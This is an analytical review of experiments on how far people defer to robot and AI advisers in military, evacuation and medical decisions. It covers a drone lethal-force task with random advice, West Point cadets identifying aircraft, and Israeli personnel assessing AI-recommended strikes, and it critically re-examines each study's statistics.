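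The researchers recorded people's behavior rather than their stated intentions, so this is strong evidence that people can rely on a robot after seeing it fail. Going to the back exit was more reasonable than it sounds, because the familiar way out led through smoke, but heading for a dark room is harder to justify. Researchers would have to stage the same fire with an ordinary illuminated arrow to learn how much the robot itself mattered. People in simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, so the researchers at Georgia Tech Research Institute suspected that the robot became an "authority figure" once people were short of time. If they are right, remembering a robot's failures may help soldiers least when they are under fire.

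### A drone task with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would also defer to a robot about lethal force. Their participants controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place:

1. Eight grey aerial photographs flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, four with a checkmark (enemies) and four with a tilde (civilian allies).
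2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant decided whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again.
4. The robot commented on the new answer, and the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot couldn't see the photographs. It agreed with the participant's first answer on half the trials and disagreed on the rest, in a fixed order, whether or not the participant was right, so its advice was no better than chance. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback on their answers during the task. The robot had told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs.

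To make participants care, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so participants could not protect civilians simply by never firing.

In the laboratory experiment, 135 undergraduates (79% women) worked either with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or with the same robot projected onto a screen. The online experiment had 423 American adults with an average age of 42. Neither experiment specifically recruited soldiers.

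| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one. In the laboratory, the odds of switching were about 1.6 times as high after an "enemy" identification, and the odds of reversing the decision about the missile were about twice as high. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill better than bad advice to hold fire. Even so, participants turned many civilians into targets because of the robot's random advice.

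### How much accuracy the advice cost

Random advice lowers accuracy because people who are usually right have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose that a person's first answer is right on a share *a* of trials, that the robot disagrees on a share *d*, and that the person then switches at a rate *r* whether or not they were right. Switching spoils *d·r·a* correct answers and repairs *d·r·*(1 − *a*) wrong ones, so:

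final accuracy = *a* − *d·r·a* + *d·r·*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *d·r·*(2*a* − 1)

If a person is right on 70 of 100 trials (*a* = 0.70), the robot disagrees on 50 (*d* = 0.5), and the person switches on 60% of those (*r* = 0.6), accuracy falls to 0.58. The person was right on 35 of the 50 disagreements and wrong on 15. Switching turns 21 of the right answers wrong and 9 of the wrong answers right, which leaves 58 correct.

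Random advice hurts skilled people most. With the same switching rate, someone who starts at 90% falls to 66%, while someone who was guessing anyway loses nothing. (A skilled person would presumably be surer of their answers and switch less.)

The accuracy figures in the last row of the table cover only the trials on which the robot disagreed, so the corresponding calculation uses *d* = 1. It predicts 46.3% for the laboratory experiment, where the reported figure was 53.8%, and 44.8% for the online experiment, where it was 41.3%.

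The students beat the prediction because they switched more often when they had been wrong. They abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, as calculated from the published figures. The researchers' statistical model also showed more switching after wrong answers. The students apparently had some idea of when they had guessed.

The online result implies that people abandoned right answers more often (70%) than wrong ones (62%), but the researchers report the opposite, as in the laboratory. Both can be true only if people's first answers were right at least 75% of the time on the trials where the robot disagreed, although their average was 65%. The paper doesn't explain this, so the exact figure of 41.3% should be treated with caution.

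Accuracy over the whole task also fell only about half as much as these falls suggest, because it hardly changed on the trials where the robot agreed. Averaging the two kinds of trial gives a final accuracy of about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, gives the accuracy of people's final choices as about 50%, but this fits only the trials where the robot disagreed.

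### Confidence and humanlike behaviour

Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. When the robot agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments, although the agreement carried no information. This could be as harmful as a reversal, because an operator who has misidentified a house and then hears a machine agree has less reason to look again.

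People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost 8 to 10 points of confidence. They had started at about 66, whereas those who switched had started at about 50, so people mostly deferred when they were unsure. Students who switched were no more confident in the robot's answer than they had been in their own, and online participants who switched were only 4 points more confident.

Having the robot in the room made no detectable difference to any of this. Online, Holbrook and colleagues compared three robots on a screen:

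- The humanoid from the laboratory, with its voice, face and gestures, got people to switch in 67.9% of disagreements.
- A box with cameras that spoke the same lines got them to switch in 68.9%.
- The same box, giving its verdict as text and never reacting to people's choices, got them to switch in 65.1%.

Talking therefore added three or four percentage points, and a human shape added nothing more. Removing the robot's face would have done very little to stop people deferring to it. The researchers think a humanlike robot might have more influence on social judgments, such as what a stranger intends. That would fit the earlier result that students' attitudes to robots mattered more when a robot judged people's motives than when it read sensors.

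Participants who thought the robot more intelligent switched more often. The researchers take this as evidence that people trusted the robot's competence and weren't just being obedient. But participants rated its intelligence after the task, when those who had often switched to agree with the robot had a motive to rate it as intelligent. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5), again after finishing.

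### Whether the participants over-trusted the robot

The participants trusted the robot more than its performance warranted, which is over-trust by definition. Whether they were unreasonable is less clear. Suppose a participant thinks that they are right 70% of the time and the robot 90%. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, so the participant should switch every time. The mistake is in the 90% estimate, and the participants had some excuse for it. The robot had claimed it could process such images and had agreed with them on a practice trial, and people expect computers to be good at spotting a checkmark on a photograph.

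Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But 12 trials are too few to show that. If a robot was right 90% of the time and a participant 70% of the time, they would disagree on about a third of trials on average, and on at least six of 12 trials about one time in five. Six disagreements should therefore have made participants only a little suspicious.

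Participants also couldn't check their answers, because they had only the memory of a picture shown for less than a second. A drone crew can often watch the footage again, ask someone else or wait. The researchers deliberately made the task hard enough to leave people uncertain but not helpless. The switching rates therefore describe people who are unsure and can't look again, which is true of some decisions to fire in war but not all.

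The lack of real stakes also matters, but it is hard to know whether it made participants defer more or less. Students got course credit and online participants got $4.50, and their mistakes harmed no one. Participants said they took the task seriously, and their reluctance to fire on supposed civilians supports this. A real gunner might be more careful because a mistake could kill a family, or might defer more because a mistake is easier to live with if a machine recommended it. Training could also make soldiers more confident in what they see, and more confident participants deferred less.

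The robot's image analysis was simulated, which is common in such research. Raees and Papangelis found simulated AI in about a third of the studies they reviewed, and they warn that people may not treat it as they would a real system. The simulation gave the researchers exact control over the robot's advice, but it also meant that the robot's errors had no pattern. A real classifier tends to fail in particular conditions, such as fog or unusual angles, and an experienced operator could learn to distrust it in those conditions.

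The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People might have switched just as often if a stranger had told them "I think that was a checkmark", so the switching may not reflect trust in AI in particular.

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the robot's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their own results cast some doubt on whether deliberation alone would be enough. Participants had as long as they liked to decide and committed to an answer before the robot spoke, yet most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed.

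### Later experiments

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the drone task by late 2026, but researchers have tested parts of the finding in other ways, with mixed results.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, provides the clearest contrary evidence. In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners for a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The cadets had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

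Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected whether cadets made the right decision, even though the cadets had room to improve. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, then in the sharper version of one set of clips the cadets were right about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only 29% of the time when he carried a camera, which means they shot most of the men with cameras.

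Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, or ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them of errors. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since the robot in the drone task had also admitted that it could be wrong. Unlike the drone participants, the cadets could see the stranger while they decided, but the labels had no significant effect even in the blurrier clips, where they should have had more influence if poor visibility makes people defer. The form of the advice may also matter, because a gunner watching a man's hands can overlook a label more easily than a person can overlook a robot that has just contradicted them.

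The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of labels. Even the most precise estimates are consistent with correct labels cutting the odds of a right decision by a third or raising them by half, compared with the average clip.

People also become warier when they can tell that a robot has made a mistake. de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu (2026) describe an experiment in which 50 people held conversations and made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Its errors made people more suspicious, especially when it behaved expressively. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes the more engaging robot as having the most to lose. Participants in the drone task never found out that the robot was wrong, so they had no reason to trust it less.

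Holbrook's laboratory has since returned to evacuation, using virtual reality with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. UC Merced's *How I AI* reports that in one study more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. People were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, which suggests that appearance may matter more in an emergency than it did in the drone task. The account is informal and gives no sample sizes, so the size of that effect is unknown.

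### A robot adviser on a moral question

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on how many civilians a commander should sacrifice to save soldiers. Unlike whether a photograph had a checkmark on it, this is a question of values rather than fact. For three months, 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19 took part in command exercises in which an adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a person.

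Afterwards, each cadet chose among five ways of ending an imaginary war.

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

Cadets first answered alone. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and answered again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they answered a third time.

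After the first advice, 20 of the 41 robot-advised cadets (49%) and 10 of the 21 human-advised cadets (48%) changed their answer. Nearly all moved towards the advice, although the test statistics imply that at least one robot-advised cadet moved the other way. After the opposite advice, 28 of these 30 changed again, as did six cadets who had not changed the first time. All 34 moved towards sparing civilians.

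Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first and then return to their own values. The results give this some support, as 16 of the 30 ended up where they had started. But every cadet received the advice in the same order. The typical cadet began at option 2, so the first recommendation pulled them away from their own view and the second pushed them back towards it. Cadets who simply followed the latest advice would have produced much the same pattern. The second recommendation probably had some influence of its own, because 20 cadets' final answers differed from their first, and 19 of those final answers were more protective of civilians. Giving half the cadets the advice in reverse order would have helped to separate the two explanations.

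The study also lacked a group that answered three times without any advice. People who hear the same question again may suspect that their first answer was wrong, or think of something they had missed. Some of the 30 might have changed their minds anyway.

Others may have changed their answers to cooperate with the researchers. When someone asks a question, offers a recommendation and then asks the question again, the purpose is fairly obvious, and a cadet on a course could easily go along with it. One, using the adviser's official name, wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death." No more than 8% of explanations showed such open deference, but people don't always know or admit why they changed an answer.

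The groups were too small to tell whether the robot and human advisers were equally persuasive, despite their similar percentages. The difference of one percentage point has a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to +27, so the robot could have been much less or much more persuasive than the person. The researchers set a threshold for treating the two advisers as equivalent but don't report whether the results met it.

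The cadets' comments show that stated trust can differ greatly from behaviour. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others in the robot group also doubted that a program could understand right and wrong. The robot group still changed their answers about as often as the cadets with a human adviser. One cadet in the human-adviser group called the adviser "an idiot". Another could not remember who the adviser was, which makes it doubtful that three months of working together had much effect on the result.

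These results are hard to call over-trust. The death tolls were already printed beside the options, so the advice contained no new facts. A cadet who switched to option 5 was giving more weight to a consideration the robot had raised, not relying on its ability to count. There is also no agreed right answer against which to calibrate trust. One can argue that the cadets should have rejected the first recommendation because soldiers have a legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but in that case those who followed the human adviser made the same mistake.

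### Yielding to a robot as much as to a person

Following a robot as readily as a person is over-trust only if the robot's advice doesn't deserve it. Suppose an adviser is right on a share *p* of trials, and makes mistakes independently of the person being advised. When the two agree, it makes no difference whose answer the person uses. When they disagree, the person takes the adviser's answer at a rate *r*. Over all trials, then:

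final accuracy = (1 − *r*)·*a* + *r·p* = *a* + *r·*(*p* − *a*)

A soldier who is right 70% of the time alone and yields in 60% of disagreements would be right 82% of the time with an adviser who is right 90% of the time. With an adviser who is guessing, the soldier would be right only 58% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. Whether the same willingness to yield helps or harms depends on whether the adviser is more accurate than the soldier.

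If a robot and a sergeant are both right 90% of the time, a soldier should defer to them equally. Deferring less to the robot would be algorithm aversion, and Israeli personnel have shown some reluctance of this kind about strikes that an AI recommended. If the robot is guessing and the sergeant isn't, deferring to them equally is over-trust in the robot. Neither Holbrook and colleagues' experiment nor Tossell and colleagues' can show that people defer to robots more than they would to an equally poor human adviser, because the first had no person to compare with the robot and the second had no measure of who was right.

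Taking a machine's advice as seriously as a person's may be sensible for everyday ethical questions. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to judge advice on dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. Participants rated GPT-4's advice as about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred it when they had to choose. However, advice can seem useful without being right, and the dilemmas usually found in a newspaper column are very different from deciding whether to bomb a house.

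One reason to be more careful with a robot, even one as accurate as a person, is that many crews may use the same software. Suppose 100 crews face similar targets, and each has a human adviser who is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. On a typical day, about ten crews get bad advice. If all 100 crews instead use one program with the same error rate, and it fails on the same kind of target everywhere, they all get bad advice on about one day in ten and none do on the other days. A soldier who defers to either adviser at the same rate is equally accurate on average, but an army using the shared program risks making the same mistake a hundred times before anyone notices.

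Researchers could test for over-trust in robots specifically by giving soldiers a human adviser in some sessions and a robot in others. Each type of adviser would be accurate in half of its sessions and poor in the other half. The soldiers would get feedback on enough practice cases to learn how good each adviser was. If they then yielded to the poor robot more often than to the equally poor human, they would be over-trusting it because it was a robot.

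## West Point cadets and wrong advice in aircraft identification

People who know more about AI may be harder to mislead than the participants in the drone task. Two linked experiments examined this using aircraft identification, where crews have made fatal mistakes both by trusting a machine and by ignoring one. In 2003, failures in the software that Patriot missile crews used to tell friendly aircraft from threats contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

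### AI knowledge and changes of answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to label aircraft as friendly or enemy, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They also scored each participant's "AI background" from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, how much the participant had heard about AI, and any experience writing code or using AI applications.

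Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in AI increases. Someone who knows nothing about AI will tend to be wary of it, while someone who knows a little may think they understand it and rely on it too much. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overrate themselves. Someone who knows a lot should recognise both its uses and its limits.

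The results roughly followed that pattern. When an AI gave the advice, people with the least background had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

Changing an answer does not by itself show automation bias, because the advice was right about half the time. Suppose two people each change 25 answers in 100. Only the first is using the advice well if she corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 5, while the second corrects 5 and introduces 20.

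Horowitz and Kahn's appendix contains better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done poorly during practice, those with little AI background improved their answers about half the time when they changed them on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with a strong background. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice, though they may also have been better educated or more careful.

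The fall at the high end of the curve is less certain than it looks. The 16% matches the result of the researchers' equation for a background score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.9, about the highest score anyone got, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as at the low end. The equation also explains very little of the variation in who switched.

Horowitz and Kahn's curve shows how switching varies with background, not with how far people overrated their background, so it does not show that overrating oneself causes over-reliance on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely on AI too little. Overrating oneself could lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance, since a person can overrate their understanding of AI or their skill at the task.

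### One round of the aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets in a required international relations course at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and found out after each whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed:

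1. An aircraft appeared with some of its features obscured, and the participant had 7 or 10 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. An adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification. The participant read that this adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it.
3. The participant saw their first answer again and kept it or changed it.

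The adviser could be an AI or a person, fully tested or still in testing, and right or wrong, which makes eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer was final.

The condition in each round was random, so the advice was on average no more accurate than a coin toss, as in the drone task. Fully tested advisers were therefore no more accurate than the others.

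The researchers used the first five test rounds to study the effect of wrong advice because these were easier. In some of the harder rounds, an important feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

### How often people followed wrong advice

Cadets followed the AI into error less than half as often as the public did.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
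| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted chance of this when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those when the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. The 8.3% and 18.2% cover only rounds when the AI was wrong, and they come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI.

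Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the error rates for wrong advice alone are about double the rates for all rounds. Twenty errors in 258 rounds (half of 516) is 7.8%, and 143 errors in 796 rounds (half of 1,592) is 18.0%. The same adjustment applies to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials. Only a quarter of the trials contained wrong advice, so participants caught about 39% of the AI's mistakes.

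When the software mislabels an aircraft, a cadet would change a right answer to a wrong one about one time in 12, and a member of the public would do so more than one time in six. The cadets' rate is based on few errors, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) doesn't overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

These rates understate how often the AI misled people who had been right, because they include rounds in which the first answer was already wrong. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 rounds with wrong advice and abandoned it in 20, or 10%. The public started with the right answer in about 414 of 796 and abandoned it in 143, or 35%. These are rough estimates, because accuracy was probably lower under time pressure, but excluding wrong first answers makes the cadets look better compared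 with the public.

The experiment couldn't test whether people miss what software fails to flag, because every aircraft was already on the screen.

### Whether cadets rejected good advice

Cadets and members of the public both seem to have rejected correct advice very often. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

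These figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI, because the researchers counted people as following advice if they changed their answer. A cadet who calls an aircraft friendly, gets the same answer from the AI and sticks with it seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

The number of rounds suggests that the analysis covers every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in 44% of rounds overall. That makes about 519 rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44), close to the 516 analysed. The same calculation for the public gives 1,580, close to the 1,592 analysed.

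The 516 is unlikely to be the number of disagreements across all ten rounds, although random advice contradicts people half the time and so could also produce that total. The model of the easier rounds predicts that the public will follow wrong advice 18.2% of the time, and it takes practically all of the 143 errors to produce that rate in those rounds alone. If the 143 errors had come from all ten rounds, the harder rounds would have produced almost none.

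If this inference is right, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would look badly biased against algorithms. The cadet would score 0% for automation bias but about 50% for algorithm aversion, because the AI would be right in half the rounds and the cadet would be counted as rejecting it each time. The reported 44% and 45% are close to that maximum.

The similar figures are also compatible with cadets being much more willing than the public to take good advice. Under the same assumption that practice accuracy carried over to the easier rounds, cadets would have agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 258 rounds in which it was right, leaving about 30 real refusals in 59 disagreements, or roughly half. The public would have agreed in about 414 of 796, leaving about 304 refusals in 382 disagreements, or 80%. These estimates would shift a good deal if the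 AI was right slightly more or less than half the time.

To measure real refusals, researchers would have to count only the rounds in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, as von Felten and colleagues did.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI as after advice from a human analyst. They therefore showed no sign of rejecting advice because it came from an algorithm, unlike the Israeli personnel mentioned earlier.

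### Responses to an adviser's testing record

Cadets changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Comparable members of the public hardly responded to the testing record (11.7% against 11.4%).

The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that cadets switched less often.

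The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of calibration. It would be sensible in real life, because extensively tested software is usually more reliable. But in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, and cadets who deferred more to a tested adviser were following advice that was still right only half the time. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about testing, which helps only if the claims are true and the tests resemble the conditions the cadets work in.

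Testing may also matter to members of the public. In the full sample of 9,000, people were significantly more likely to switch their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested. They deferred most to a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they deferred more to an AI than to a person.

### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets some AI, along with military decision-making and the responsible use of technology. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this makes appropriate use of AI more likely, though they say they cannot definitively prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is more confident. The study did not randomly assign participants to receive the training, and the cadets differed from the public in several other ways.

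Skill at the task is probably the most important factor. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The public scored 52% in practice, which is barely better, and the spread of their scores was close to what guessing would produce. Many of them either had not learned to tell the aircraft apart or were not trying very hard.

As in the drone task, random advice hurts the accuracy of skilled people more. Someone who is right 52% of the time loses 2 percentage points of accuracy by always following it, while a cadet who is right 77% of the time loses 27. The cadets therefore had a much better reason to keep their first answer, whatever they had learned about AI. In the full public survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, while those who identified none correctly did so more than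 25% of the time.

A gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy. But this adjustment may not remove the effect of skill, because skill has two opposing effects. Skilled people are more often right at first, which gives wrong advice more chances to mislead them, but they are also harder to persuade. Suppose one person starts out right 50% of the time and gives up 30% of those right answers when the AI contradicts them, while another starts out right 75% of the time and gives up 20%. Both follow wrong advice in 15% of rounds, so the model would show no effect of skill even though the second person is better at resisting wrong advice.

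AI knowledge doesn't explain the gap well either. Cadets scored much higher for AI background than the public (0.41 against 0.25), but background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the model. If anything, people with more background followed it slightly more. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along the earlier curve, towards the well-calibrated end. That fits the raw averages from the 2022 survey, where switching peaked at a background score of around 0.2. In the fitted equation, however, the peak is at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet close to the point where people switch most.

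Stated attitudes do not explain why cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. Cadets' average score for trust in AI was slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59). They were also more excited about AI and saw more benefits in it, but were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

The three years between the surveys are another problem, since the public answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues offer three replies:

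- The task is the same in any year and doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is true of recognising a wing tip, but the experiment is about whether people take an AI's word for it, which may well have changed.
- The average person still knows little about AI, especially outside the United States, and so would behave much as before. Yet the paper also says that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly come from greater exposure since 2022. Young people outside West Point have had that exposure too.
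- The main difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the public survey does not affect. But this takes for granted that training, and not something else about the cadets, is what matters.

A public sample from 2025 might have followed wrong advice more often or less often. Either result would fit Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because people who gain some knowledge can move towards its peak or past it.

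The two groups also differed in nationality. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, with an average of 78 people from each. The model does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans from the public sample would be an easy check, though that group would be small.

The cadets may also have taken the survey more seriously. Their course director emailed 529 of them and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course, and fewer than half completed it. Volunteers who respond to their own instructor are likely to be more conscientious than people answering a polling company. The cadets may also have been more careful than average before their training.

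The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may be real, but this comparison can't separate the effect of their AI classes from those of skill, effort, selection and the year of the survey. Horowitz told Defense One only that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a class to take the AI course before the aircraft task and half to take it afterwards.

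### Evidence from other professions

Experience in a job can make people harder to mislead, even if they have no training in AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online participants answered questions about teaching. When an AI gave them wrong answers without explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly.

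*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

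Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the others after adjustment. Their loss on those three cases was probably about twice as large, because the other three recommendations contained no planted errors. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

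Another trial suggests that specific information about an AI's reliability can help even trained users. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgment of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light could warn a doctor about a particular recommendation, unlike the description of an adviser's testing in the aircraft task.

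Armed forces can also tell people when to defer to a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that militaries may be unusually well placed to manage over-reliance because they control how their people test, train with and use machines. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better and their corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can make that rule because it knows the computer is better at this task. An analyst looking at a half-hidden aircraft has to judge who is more likely to be right each time the software disagrees.

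## Israeli personnel and AI-recommended strikes

Officers who approve air strikes also have to decide how much to trust software, and they may never learn whether it was right about the people they killed. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied such decisions in *Black Box Warfare*, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July 2026. Their two experiments included a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, far more than any of the military studies above. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system rather than human intelligence officers.

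Press reports about the war in Gaza seem to contradict the experiments. In 2024, an Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked for bombing. The officer's account and the experiments could both be accurate, because people may distrust a system when they are free to choose but still approve its targets when their orders and workload give them little chance to question them.

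### Two experiments with a replica of a targeting system

The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which military personnel assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. Participants therefore made decisions rather than rating their trust, but the strikes were imaginary.

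*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants' preference for human intelligence was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. This preference disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The detailed scenarios showed three points of source data, according to a reader who described the paper's figures in a comment on Schneier on Security.

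Shereshevsky gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and a sample this large can detect fairly small ones. If each experiment had about 1,000 people and split them evenly between the two sources, a gap of six or seven percentage points would be statistically significant. A gap of 30 points would be much more informative about how personnel see AI.

Algorithm aversion of this kind can be reasonable. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about 90% of targets and the AI about 80%. The officer wants to be 75% sure before approving a strike that endangers nobody else, and 85% sure if it would kill several civilians. This officer will approve strikes recommended by either source in the first case, but only those recommended by analysts in the second. The approval gap can therefore widen with collateral damage even if people have no special dislike of algorithms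 when lives are at stake, as long as they think the AI is somewhat less accurate, which may be true.

Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Comparing an AI with a human adviser can show whether people defer to the AI more, but people can over-rely on both. For example, if officers approved 75% of an analyst's mistaken targets and 65% of an AI's, they would be warier of the AI but would still approve most of its mistakes.

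### Whether more information improved the decisions

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* describes the added information as "explainable AI" and credits it with more thoughtful evaluations. But approval rates don't show whether people approved the right strikes, so the gap could have closed without any improvement in judgment.

Suppose an AI recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 would hit the wrong person. Suppose also that officers would approve 70 of the 100 if a human analyst had recommended them. The table shows two ways extra information could close the gap.

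| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the information** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **With it, if judgment improves** | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| **With it, if officers simply approve more** | 54 | 16 | 70 |

Both outcomes would look the same in a comparison of approval rates, though four times as many wrongly identified people would die in the second as in the first. The gap could also close if officers became stricter about the analysts' strikes after seeing the evidence behind them.

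To tell these apart, researchers could give officers old cases in which the military later established who the person was. Some of the cases would be mistaken identifications, and the researchers would count how many of these mistakes the officers caught with and without the source data.

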